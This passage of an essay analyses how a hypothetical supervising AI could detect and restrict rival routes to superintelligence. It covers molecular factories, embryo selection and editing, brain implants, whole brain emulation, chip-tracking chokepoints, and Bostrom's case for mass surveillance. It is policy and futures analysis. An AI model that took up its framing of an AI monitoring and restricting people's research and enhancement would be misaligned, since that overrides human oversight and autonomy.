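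Phoenix and Drexler argue that output can grow exponentially without any machine that lives in the wild. In a desktop factory, the molecular arms stay fixed in place. The factory receives prepared chemicals, power and a design, and it can make the parts of a second factory the same way it makes anything else. It does not need to move around, digest natural materials or mutate. Somebody who wanted a free-living replicator would have to add mobility and the ability to digest natural materials, and fit everything into a tiny package, for little commercial gain. Phoenix and Drexler would prohibit such devices anyway. They consider weapons the greater problem, because these would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment.

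Their argument is convincing about accidents, but the danger of deliberate misuse remains. If a one-kilogram factory needs a whole day to copy itself, which is a cautious assumption, there would be about a tonne of factories after ten days and about a thousand tonnes after 20. The first tonne could fit in an ordinary building, and its owners' work might look like civilian manufacturing until they switched to making weapons. A rival government that noticed three weeks late could be badly outproduced.

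A supervisor could not ignore a desktop factory just because it made no weapons. The Foresight Institute gives a laptop with a billion processors as an example of what such a factory could make cheaply, and cheap computing would help others build rival minds sooner.

People would lose almost nothing if free-living replicators were banned, but banning factories would also take away the medical and economic benefits. A supervisor might instead allow factories that accept only approved designs, but each one would need protection against tampering, since a single unlocked factory could make more unlocked factories. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* opposes any ban on the research, arguing that it would fail and would mostly hold back responsible groups working on defences. A supervisor might be able to enforce a ban, but it would still hold those groups back.

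### Smalley, Jones and the National Research Council

All of this assumes that mechanosynthesis can produce complicated machines. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that it could not. A reaction involves several neighbouring atoms, so he thought full control would require several manipulators in a space about a nanometre across, where they would not fit because they are also made of atoms. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also objected that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom that had bonded to a manipulator might not detach at the right moment.

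Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In a 2003 exchange with Smalley in *Chemical & Engineering News*, he pointed to enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins in cells, as evidence that precise construction does not require a separate grip on every atom. Smalley answered that these work in water and asked how anything like them could make steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler said his factories would be dry and would rely on mechanical positioning. Both had a point, since ribosomes prove that molecular machines can build complex molecules to a plan but leave open whether other machines could build diamond gears in a vacuum.

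The British physicist Richard Jones, who wrote *Soft Machines* (2004), accepted that nanoscale machines are possible, since cells are full of them. He doubted that rigid gears and bearings were a good way to make them. Heat would shake the parts, and surfaces would stick together. Atoms on the surface of a small diamond part might rearrange themselves into a different shape. He also asked how much energy friction would waste, how a factory could take in raw material without letting in contaminants, and what practical steps would lead from existing laboratories to the finished machine.

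Freitas and Merkle gave their most detailed answer on the chemistry in a 2008 computational study. They proposed nine molecular tools for building diamond, calculated 65 reaction sequences, including ones for making and recharging the tools, and checked hundreds of unwanted side reactions. Hydrogen atoms on the finished surface would keep it from rearranging. The study is a serious reply to the question about surfaces and a partial reply to the question about practical steps, but it does not settle whether fast machinery would work at room temperature.

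The US National Research Council examined the issue in a 2006 review requested by Congress. Advocates were able to present their case; *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix, 2005) expands on a presentation Phoenix gave to a committee at its invitation. The review concluded that people could calculate how such systems might perform but could not reliably predict their eventual speed, error rates or efficiency, or which line of research would achieve them. It recommended funding research that could produce experimental demonstrations. That was reasonable given the evidence in 2006, and researchers have since produced some of those demonstrations.

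### What laboratories could do by 2026

The most relevant experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, with Freitas and Merkle among the co-authors. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that reverses the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope. Normally a sharp metal tip moves over a surface and maps it with a tiny electric current. In the inverted version, tall molecules standing on a silicon wafer serve as the tips, and a flat silicon chip moves above them. The chip is also the workpiece, so the same molecule can image the building site and then react with it.

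In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used a silicon chip with a hydrogen coating that made it unreactive. They removed two hydrogen atoms to create a pair of reactive sites, then used a voltage to strip a protective iodine atom from a tool molecule, exposing two carbon atoms. With the voltage at zero, they brought the chip and tool together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair. The carbon pair bonded to the silicon, and its bond to the tool broke when the chip moved away. They did this at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero.

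A single transfer succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team placed nine pairs in the shape of an X and added new pairs to old ones, forming chains of four carbon atoms. Building two such chains side by side took four transfers, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing the structure without an error.

Reactions on bare silicon were harder to control. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that the same kind of tool deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it removed a silicon atom instead. They then made a new tool with shorter legs and with carbon in place of one germanium atom. It removed silicon in all 163 attempts, at either 4 or 77 kelvin, and the team used it to make an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten atoms in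 sequence.

These results show that Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem is real, but that chemists can change which bond breaks by redesigning the tool or preparing the surface. The tool also doesn't need other tools to control the neighbouring atoms, because the hydrogen coating keeps most of them from reacting. Smalley was therefore wrong if he meant that positional chemistry is impossible, though each new reaction may need its own solution. The experiments do much less to answer Jones, because extreme cold suppresses the thermal motion he worried about and nobody has yet built a moving part this way.

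Current tools are very far from being able to build Drexler's replicator. At a success rate of 93 per cent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is below one in a thousand, and Drexler allowed a billion atoms for his replicator. Even a single tool that placed two atoms every second without mistakes would take almost 16 years to place that many. No tool yet works continuously, because Cowie and colleagues move the chip to a fresh molecule after each transfer. Blue and colleagues do report removing a stray silicon atom, which they describe as a preliminary form of error correction.

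The evidence also warrants some caution because both 2026 papers are preprints by company staff. Blue and colleagues declare patents and financial interests, and the company keeps the underlying data private as intellectual property. The researchers identify the structures mainly by comparing microscope images with simulations, although the reaction statistics and repeated builds make a simple misreading less likely.

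According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019), the government put 40 million Canadian dollars into the company's 220-million-dollar project to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing. The company's sister firm makes banknotes and passports, and one intended use is security features that counterfeiters cannot copy. The press release was about jobs, but the project it described was the best-developed example of the dangerous nanotechnology that a supervisor would be looking for.

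Another route starts from biology. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency supports 11 teams under a £50 million programme, which the agency's *Universal Fabricators* describes as using proteins to assemble materials such as optical fibres, membranes and magnets. AI has made it much easier to predict how proteins fold and to design new ones. But Jayapurna says in *Universal Fabricators Programme Thesis* that researchers cannot yet program proteins to organise themselves into large structures with many functions. The programme's minimum target is to produce more than a gram of solid material a month. Its proteins are templates for ordinary materials, and none of its goals requires a machine that copies itself.

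DNA offers moving parts that are easier to program. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group at New York University built a small assembly line in which a DNA walker collected gold particles from DNA machines along its path. In 2018 a German team built a DNA arm that electric fields could steer. These devices position components that chemists have already made, and they are much softer than the diamond machinery in Drexler's designs. They could still help build an early assembler.

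### The stages before a self-copying factory

Along the mechanosynthesis route, a developer would probably have to pass through seven stages:

1. a single reaction at a chosen place;
2. a short sequence of reactions on a surface;
3. long, reliable sequences that build in three dimensions, with reusable tools and error correction;
4. working parts, such as a bearing or a new tool tip;
5. a complete molecular arm that can do mechanosynthesis and help to build another arm;
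6. many arms working in parallel, producing visible amounts of material;
7. a factory that can make all its own parts from supplied chemicals, power and instructions.

The Ottawa group has reached the second stage. The list omits a free-living replicator because a developer could finish the factory without making one.

A ban would have to begin before anyone completed stage five, with licensing and inspection from stage three, when the signs of a serious project might first become clear. Before stage five, production is limited by the number of microscopes and skilled operators, but at that stage, arms that help to make arms can begin to remove the limit. Stage six is uncomfortably late, since the remaining work may be mostly design on a computer, and waiting until stage seven would be reckless because one factory could quickly become a tonne of factories. Starting at stage one would outlaw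 experiments that could help to make better electronics and would add little safety. If AGI were doing the research, however, progress from stage three to stage five might be so quick that the ban itself would have to begin at stage three.

The list also fits only one route to molecular manufacturing. Phoenix expected that any of several quite different routes could lead to it, and a protein-based system might reach mass production without passing through stages one to five in this form. A supervisor would need a rule based on what a system can do, whatever its chemistry. The rule would have to single out systems that can copy their own productive machinery and that people can also program to make a wide range of other products, because the first condition alone would include every yeast cell.

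## Radical brain enhancement as a target

Unlike a molecular factory, which would be a machine that inspectors could find and lock, brain enhancement would take place in embryos, skulls or computers. Its main routes are at very different stages of development. Some companies already screen embryos for intelligence, and others hope to edit embryos, saying their aim is to prevent inherited disease. Surgeons implant electrodes that restore some speech and movement to paralysed people. Scientists have mapped the complete brain of a fruit fly, but nobody has fully emulated any animal on a computer.

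### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection starts with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises several eggs and grows the embryos for five or six days. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads its genetic variants and calculates a polygenic score for a trait. This score is a sum of the variants that large population studies have linked to the trait, each weighted by the strength of the link. The parents then have the embryo with the highest score implanted. Selection does not change the embryo's DNA, so it can only produce a child the parents could have conceived without it.

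How much this helps depends on how widely the scores vary within one family. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, modelled the choice. Let σ be the standard deviation of the trait in the population, which is 15 points for IQ, and let r² be the share of the population's variance that the score explains. Embryos with the same parents have only half the variance in scores that unrelated people have. The average gain from taking the best of n embryos is then

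gain = eₙ × σr / √2,

where eₙ is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Going from ten embryos to a hundred therefore raises the gain by only about 60 per cent, while a score that explained four times as much variance would double it.

The best-known estimates are in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their table of gains, they assumed that embryos from one couple would vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, which makes the best of ten 11.5 points better than a random one. By the formula above, a standard deviation of 7.5 points requires a score that explains half of the variance in the population. No existing score explains that much. The one that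 Karavani and colleagues tested explained 4.3 per cent, and a newer one, described in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, explains 12 per cent of the variance in general cognitive ability at age 25.

The table applies the formula to all three scores. Gains are in IQ points.

| Number of embryos | Score explains 50% (Shulman and Bostrom's assumption) | Score explains 12% | Score explains 4.3% |
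|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 11.9 | 7.1 |

Karavani and colleagues checked their model by simulating embryos from the genomes of randomly paired young Greek men. The best of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points, and the best of five, a typical number for one IVF cycle, gained about 2.5. Individual results would vary widely around these averages. Even if the genetic score explained 15 per cent of the variance and parental data accounted for everything else that is heritable, the chosen child of average parents would have a 95 per cent chance of an IQ between 88 and 125. The child would have about a one-in-four chance of scoring below the population average.

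### Why the scores work less well between siblings

These calculations assume that a score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers. The review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* gives two reasons why it does not. A score can partly reflect ancestry, and therefore the different environments in which people of different ancestry live. Parents who carry a variant may also provide a home that helps their children, which makes the variant's effect look larger than it is. Embryos from one couple share ancestry and home, so neither effect helps to predict how they will differ. The problem mostly affects cognitive and behavioural traits, which are the traits relevant to brain enhancement.

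*Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* found that predictions of IQ and school achievement were on average 60 per cent weaker within families than between them. If the newer score weakened as much within families, its 5.7 points for the best of ten would fall to about 2.3. This is a rough guide, because the 60 per cent comes from older scores.

Advocates are more hopeful. *How to Make Superbabies*, a post on LessWrong, puts the gain at about 6 points with ten embryos and 11.5 with 200. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical article, also gives 6 points for ten embryos but notes that a person's score typically differs by 8 points between two tests a month apart. Parents would lose some of the gain if the best embryo failed to implant or the pregnancy miscarried. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent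 writer Gwern Branwen modelled these losses using the polygenic scores available in 2016 and found that they reduced a theoretical gain of about 3 points to between 0.4 and 0.7.

Even so, the service is on the market. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) mentions companies that screen embryos for IQ and height as well as disease. Professional societies have warned that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. One round of selection is almost irrelevant to a supervising AI looking for rival minds.

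### Many generations in a dish

Repeated selection could be much more powerful. Laboratories would choose the best embryos, derive stem cells from them, turn those cells into sperm and eggs, and cross these to make new embryos. They would then repeat the cycle without anyone being born in between. Shulman and Bostrom expected the step from stem cells to sperm and eggs to take six months or less. A dozen rounds would then take about six years, compared with at least 180 years for a dozen human generations, using Bostrom's minimum of 15 years per generation.

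EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says the method could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations, which for IQ are 15 points each. Shulman and Bostrom thought ordinary embryo selection would have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, whereas sperm and eggs made from stem cells could allow very large changes. The main obstacle is making these sperm and eggs reliably from human stem cells. Inbreeding is another obstacle. To avoid its harms, a laboratory would have to start with many donors or use some of the selection to remove harmful variants. The resulting children would also be less closely related to the couple raising them, so fewer couples might want to use the method.

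Nobody knows how people would turn out if their genetic scores were several standard deviations beyond any in the data. A score that works within the present range might fail there, and the developers would have to wait for the first children to grow up to find out.

### Editing the embryo

Gene editing would rewrite DNA instead of choosing among existing versions. The classic tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, and the cell's own repairs then make the change. Two newer methods, base editing and prime editing, are more precise. *Embryo editing for intelligence* (2016) points out that editing has a clear advantage over selection because it could in principle work on a single embryo.

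Editing an embryo also requires knowing which variants actually affect intelligence. A polygenic score can use a variant that only lies near one of these, since people usually inherit the two together, but editing that neighbour would not raise intelligence. And because thousands of variants influence intelligence, each edit would add very little. If, for illustration, one correct edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 30 points would take 150 edits. If each had a 99 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all did would be about 22 per cent. The tool might also change DNA in the wrong place, or change only some of the embryo's cells, a condition called mosaicism.

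The companies now working on embryos have the easier aim of correcting a single known mutation. NPR visited Origin Genomics in New York, where scientists use stem cells from donated embryos to test which editing tools might safely repair inherited defects. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, has raised $30 million, according to Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and its founder says it has no present plans to implant an edited embryo. Eight years after He Jiankui announced the first edited babies, US law still forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

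Some scientists doubt that the companies will stop at preventing disease. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that they are really in the business of improving babies. Cathy Tie, who runs Origin Genomics, denies this. Others do want improvement. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting in Berkeley where around 100 people discussed editing embryos to prevent disease and to produce smarter and stronger humans.

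Repairing a mutation for Tay-Sachs disease takes one well-understood change, while a large rise in intelligence would take hundreds of changes to healthy DNA. Inspectors could distinguish the two by the number and location of the edits, so a supervisor would not have to determine what the companies intend.

### Implants

A brain-computer interface usually records from electrodes in a part of the brain that controls movement. A program learns which patterns of activity accompany an attempt to move or speak, and turns new patterns into cursor movements or words. In 2023 a team at Stanford enabled a woman with motor neurone disease to communicate at 62 words a minute. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis decoded another patient's attempted speech with about 97 per cent accuracy. By September 2025 Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, had implanted its device in 12 people with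 severe paralysis.

These are large improvements in people's lives, but the users are recovering abilities that most people have. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. Experiments on memory come closer to enhancement. In 2018 a team led from Wake Forest University in North Carolina recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, while epilepsy patients successfully recalled things. When the team played similar patterns back through electrodes, the patients' short-term memory improved by about 35 per cent. Epilepsy often damages memory, though, so the experiment does not show that the method would help a healthy brain.

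No implant has measurably raised anyone's general intelligence, and Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that this would be hard to do. The eyes already send the brain about ten million bits a second, so a lack of incoming information does not limit a healthy person, and an implant that only supplied more would offer little that a screen does not. To make someone radically more intelligent, an implant would have to do part of the thinking. Engineers do not know how to connect a machine to the brain's reasoning in that way, and healthy people would have to accept brain surgery to try it.

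### Emulating a brain

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the first detailed roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008. They estimated that emulation would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if it were enough to model neurons as simply exchanging pulses, and 10²² if the electrical behaviour of each cell's branches also mattered. The largest supercomputers have since passed the lower figure.

The main barrier has turned out to be a lack of good experimental data rather than hardware, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). Researchers need both a connectome, which is a map of all the neurons and their connections, and recordings of the neurons at work. The fuller *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes several complete connectomes of the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. Other teams have scanned larval zebrafish brains of about 100,000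 neurons, and people are now checking the connections traced by computer.

Mapping connectomes has become much cheaper. The first, of a worm with about 300 neurons, cost around 16,000 dollars per neuron in 1986, and recent zebrafish work costs about 100. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one would cost 8.6 trillion dollars at the zebrafish rate. If the cost fell to a dollar per neuron, as the 2025 summary projects for around 2030, the total would be 86 billion dollars. A large government could afford that, but the estimate holds only if methods for tiny brains also work on a huge one.

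Mapping even a mouse brain would be difficult and expensive. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of 200 to 300 million dollars to image a mouse brain and 7 to 21 billion for people to correct the result. The imaging alone would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume, so at the same pace it would take more than a quarter of a million microscope-years. Cheaper microscopy and automatic correction could change these figures, and AI is likely to help with both.

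A map of a brain is also not yet an emulation of it. A team has simulated the whole fly brain, using simple model neurons that add up incoming signals and fire when the total passes a threshold. According to *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation*, the simulation had no body, and the simulation study's first author has since joined Eon Systems, a company that wants to emulate humans. Almost 40 years after scientists mapped the worm's 300 neurons, models reproduce only specific behaviours. Other groups have run simulations near the scale of the human brain, but with simplified biology and without any particular person's connections.

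In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists estimate that full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish larva could be three to eight years away. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

### Decades for a child, days for a copy

The main reason for a supervisor to treat these routes differently is how long they take. A child from an embryo that parents choose in 2026 will not be doing research before the late 2040s. The supervisor would have years to see how such children turned out and to change its rules before they had children of their own.

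Slow gains could still add up over Goertzel's 200-year term, which is eight generations of 25 years. A family that gained 3 IQ points per generation would be 24 points ahead, and one that gained 11.5 would be 92 ahead, if its choice of partners kept supplying new variation. Nobody can say what a 92-point gain would mean, because IQ tests rank people against a population and no population scores that high. But people with such a gain might begin to pose a problem for a supervising AI that is not allowed to improve itself quickly.

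An emulation would not need to grow up, and if it ran at 1,000 times the speed of a brain, it would live through 20 years in about a week. If it learned a skill, its owner could make as many skilled copies as the hardware allowed. At that speed, a thousand copies would do a million years of thinking in a year. Vinge argued that speed and numbers may not make up for a lower quality of mind, but the copies could spend that time working out how to improve themselves.

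The ban on emulation would have to take effect before anyone ran the first human emulation, because it would be very easy to copy afterwards. The supervisor could wait to intervene in iterated embryo selection until somebody wanted to implant an embryo, and it could limit the number of changes made by gene editing. Brain implants that restore speech or movement need little more than ordinary medical regulation, but the supervisor would have reason to intervene if a device began to take over reasoning or to connect several brains into one working unit.

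### Where treatment ends

Bostrom and Rebecca Roache discuss enhancement as the improvement of basic human capacities in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* (2008). That covers much of ordinary life. In a 2018 analysis of studies with more than 600,000 participants, the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that an extra year of schooling raises IQ by roughly one to five points. A year at school may thus raise IQ as much as choosing the best of ten embryos. Stimulants prescribed for attention disorders also slightly improve some healthy people's performance on certain tasks.

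The obvious rule, allowing treatment of illness but not improvement of healthy people, would sort interventions more by their purpose than by the abilities they produce. A drug that restored 30 IQ points to a patient with dementia would be treatment, and the same drug might add 10 to a healthy physicist. The physicist's smaller gain could matter to the supervisor, while the patient's would threaten nobody. The rule would also be easy to evade, because a clinic could describe almost any improvement as prevention of later decline.

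The supervisor could instead forbid results beyond the present human range. If IQ followed a bell curve even at the extremes, the highest in a population of eight billion would be about 195, although no test can measure this reliably. A limit at that level would still allow schools, drugs, current implants and ordinary embryo selection. But nobody can test an embryo's intelligence, and by the time the child could take a test, they would be a person with rights over their own brain. The supervisor would therefore have to judge procedures in advance by their predicted gains, and those predictions would be least reliable for radical procedures, which nobody would have tried before.

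Small steps are also hard to limit. If the supervisor limited only the size of each step, a radical change could still happen in ten stages. To limit the total, it would have to track families across centuries. Modest gains also matter more when many people have them. If everybody's IQ rose by 6 points and the spread stayed the same, about five times as many people would exceed 160. But that would take near-universal use, and IVF accounted for only 2.6 per cent of US births in 2023, according to Undark. If only those children gained the 6 points, the number above 160 would rise by about a tenth.

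So any limit on enhancement would be partly arbitrary, as a speed limit is. The supervisor could accept that if it set the limit far above ordinary medicine and education. The harder cases would be those near the top of the range, where it would matter most whether more intelligence makes the world safer.

### The case for smarter people

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. They favour making some people more intelligent so that those people can solve the problems that today's researchers cannot. They argue that designing a safe superintelligence is beyond the best current scientists, who cannot reliably tell a sound plan from one that merely looks sound. Much more intelligent people might see the errors before anyone built the machine. They would also start out with human feelings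 and attachments, which nobody yet knows how to give to an AI.

Shulman and Bostrom treat human ability as a major input to scientific progress, and Bostrom has argued that more competent people would better oversee the arrival of machine intelligence. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers whether emulation could multiply how much thinking trusted people could do during the critical period.

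If this is right, Goertzel's rule would waste the time it gained, because it would deny people the means to get better at preparing for the Singularity. A Nanny could do the research itself, but then humans would have to trust its conclusions about its own successor without being able to check them. More intelligent humans would be the natural choice to check those conclusions.

Timing is the weakest part of the argument. Children whose parents select or edit embryos now would reach working age in the 2040s, and AI systems already do some AI research. Iterated embryo selection does not exist yet, and human emulation looks even further off. Enhancement could therefore help only if somebody first stopped AI development for decades. Yudkowsky accepts this and also calls for that halt. But people who doubt that governments could agree on one have little reason to expect enhanced scientists to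 arrive in time, and in the meantime any extra talent could just as easily go into building AI faster.

### What the enhanced might do with their advantage

Another reply is that enhanced people might want power for themselves. People can be ambitious, loyal to their own group and contemptuous of those who seem slow, and greater intelligence would make them better at acting on all of these motives. The first users would also be unrepresentative. Rich parents can pay for more IVF cycles and embryos, and a government running an enhancement programme would probably want the results to serve the state. Branwen expected that if current IVF patients could choose among hundreds of embryos each, their children would dominate elite positions in the next generation.

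How serious this is depends on the route. Genetically enhanced children would grow up over two decades among everybody else, in many families and countries, and most would probably have conflicting interests. They might form a privileged class, but they would have trouble taking over the world before anyone noticed. Emulations are more worrying because a thousand copies of one person would start with the same memories and aims, so they could cooperate far more easily than a thousand strangers. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that an emulated human would in a sense be an aligned or mostly aligned AGI, but warns that such a person would be extremely powerful and cut off from humanity.

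A supervisor that took both arguments seriously might permit enhancement that spreads slowly through many people and forbid the kinds that could put a few individuals far ahead. On this view, wide access to embryo screening would be safer than a secret enhancement programme, even if the screening raised average intelligence more. Such a policy would give the world some of the better judgement that Yudkowsky hopes for, though probably not people as exceptional as his plan requires.

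## Recognising a dangerous project before it succeeds

A supervisor can stop or license only the projects it knows about. The largest AI projects are fairly easy to find, because each needs tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town, but a laboratory that edits embryos needs only a few rooms and the sort of equipment fertility clinics already own. The supervisor would also have to distinguish forbidden projects from permitted ones that use the same tools, and keep doing so for 200 years.

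### The traces each technology leaves

A monitor could follow what a project buys, which instruments it runs, whom it hires and what its staff publish. It could also watch computing, power use and clinical records. The table lists the most useful signs and the ordinary work that also produces them.

| Technology | Most useful signs | Ordinary work with the same signs |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Chip orders, new data centres, heavy power use, long training runs | Cloud computing, commercial AI services |
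| Molecular nanotechnology | Low-temperature microscopes, unusual tool molecules, recruitment of surface chemists | University physics, chip research |
| Genetic enhancement | DNA tests on embryos, editing supplies, large stem-cell cultures, birth records | Fertility treatment, research on inherited disease |
| Brain implants | Device manufacture, brain surgery, hospital follow-up | Treatment of paralysis and epilepsy |
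| Whole brain emulation | Fleets of electron microscopes, enormous data stores, supercomputer time | Brain research |

Power use is a good guide to the size of an AI project. A modern AI chip needs more than a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, so 100,000 of them need over 100 megawatts. Satellite images can show the substations and cooling plant. But an operator can use the same chips to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, and an inspector would need some information about the software to know which.

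Nanotechnology is harder to see in its early stages. The Ottawa group is visible mainly because its members publish preprints, file patents and accept government money. A secret project would avoid all three, so a monitor would have to look for other signs, such as purchases of microscopes, vacuum equipment and liquid helium, which many physics departments also buy. A halt in publishing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A monitor could look for a similar halt among surface chemists, although people also stop publishing when they join a company.

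Gene editing would leave evidence in the child. A newborn normally has around 70 mutations that neither parent carries, so hundreds of inserted variants would stand out if a laboratory compared the child's genome with both parents'. A single round of embryo selection leaves no such trace, because it changes no DNA. Testing newborns would come too late to prevent a birth, but the child would still be two decades from doing research. To detect editing before birth, the supervisor would have to rely on clinic records, which a clinic can falsify.

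A project to emulate a human brain would be very hard to hide during the scanning. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times as large, so a map at the same resolution would need about 1.7 million petabytes. Running the finished emulation could be much less conspicuous. Sandberg and Bostrom's lower estimate of the computing power required, 10¹⁸ operations a second, corresponds on paper to about a thousand current AI chips, which would fit unnoticed into a large commercial data centre. The supervisor would therefore have to find the project before the scanning was finished.

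### Chips, microscopes and clinics

A technology is much easier to monitor when it has a chokepoint, a scarce input that lets somebody watch or block it. AI chips are the clearest example. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes what governments would need in order to halt AI development, and notes that production of these chips is concentrated in dozens of highly advanced factories. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

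The paper rates the technological readiness of each measure as high, medium or low. High means that no technological hurdle remains, medium means that real-world use would take significant effort, and low means that nobody has a working prototype or that important aspects remain undefined. The table lists some of the measures.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
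| Watching for the construction of new chip factories | High |
| Inspecting data centres periodically | High |
| Controls at the data centre, such as switches that disable chips | High |
| Tracking key researchers | High |
| Inspecting chip factories | Medium |
| Monitoring researchers' computers and activities | Medium |
| Location tracking built into the chips | Low |
| Monitoring AI work through software | Low |
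| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |

Most of the measures that are ready involve watching buildings, shipments and people. Methods for remotely detecting where a chip is or what it is doing are mostly unfinished. Barnett and colleagues' ratings, which they call preliminary, cover only technology. Tracking researchers scores high because it needs no new invention, even though many researchers would presumably object.

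This chokepoint will weaken if nobody uses it. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, and they warn that tracking chips gets harder the longer governments wait. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a project needs. If that number halved every year, for example, a project that first needed 100,000 chips would need about 100 after ten years. Tracking chip shipments would then no longer be enough, so the paper also considers banning some algorithmic research and surveilling the people who do it. A working molecular factory could remove the chokepoint by making chips without the existing suppliers.

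The other technologies do not have such a narrow supply chain. Scanning tunnelling microscopes have existed since 1981, and hobbyists have built simple ones at home. Only a few companies make most of the world's gene sequencers, so a supervisor could track new sales, but many thousands of machines are already in use and some fit in a pocket. Thousands of fertility clinics operate around the world.

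A supervisor could create some chokepoints. One proposal for biology is to end unrestricted sales of DNA synthesis machines and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. Something similar might work for embryo screening, since many clinics already send cells to outside laboratories for testing. Such chokepoints would be less useful against a rich or determined group that could build its own equipment.

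### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The DNA proposal comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which also contains the best-known argument for watching everybody. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck.

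Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government might ban nuclear physics, but somebody would leak the secret or rediscover it. Confiscating the materials would also fail, because they are everywhere. Harsh punishment would deter most people, but a few hundred who were not deterred could still destroy a few hundred cities.

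The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from acting illegally;
- the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake;
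- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

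Nick Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable. In Type 1, it lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. In Type 2a, it gives a few powerful actors, usually states, strong incentives to cause such destruction. In Type 2b, a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster. In Type 0, the technology has a hidden danger that destroys civilisation by accident.

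The argument for preventive policing mainly concerns Type 1. Some people cannot be deterred, and Bostrom thinks that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one person may be enough if the weapon is powerful. Restricting materials fails if they are already common. The remaining option is to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack.

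Bostrom illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device that everybody wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies the wearer's movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a human officer reviews the recording and may ask the wearer for an explanation or send an inspector. Wearers could not hide information by encrypting it, because the cameras would record what they type and read.

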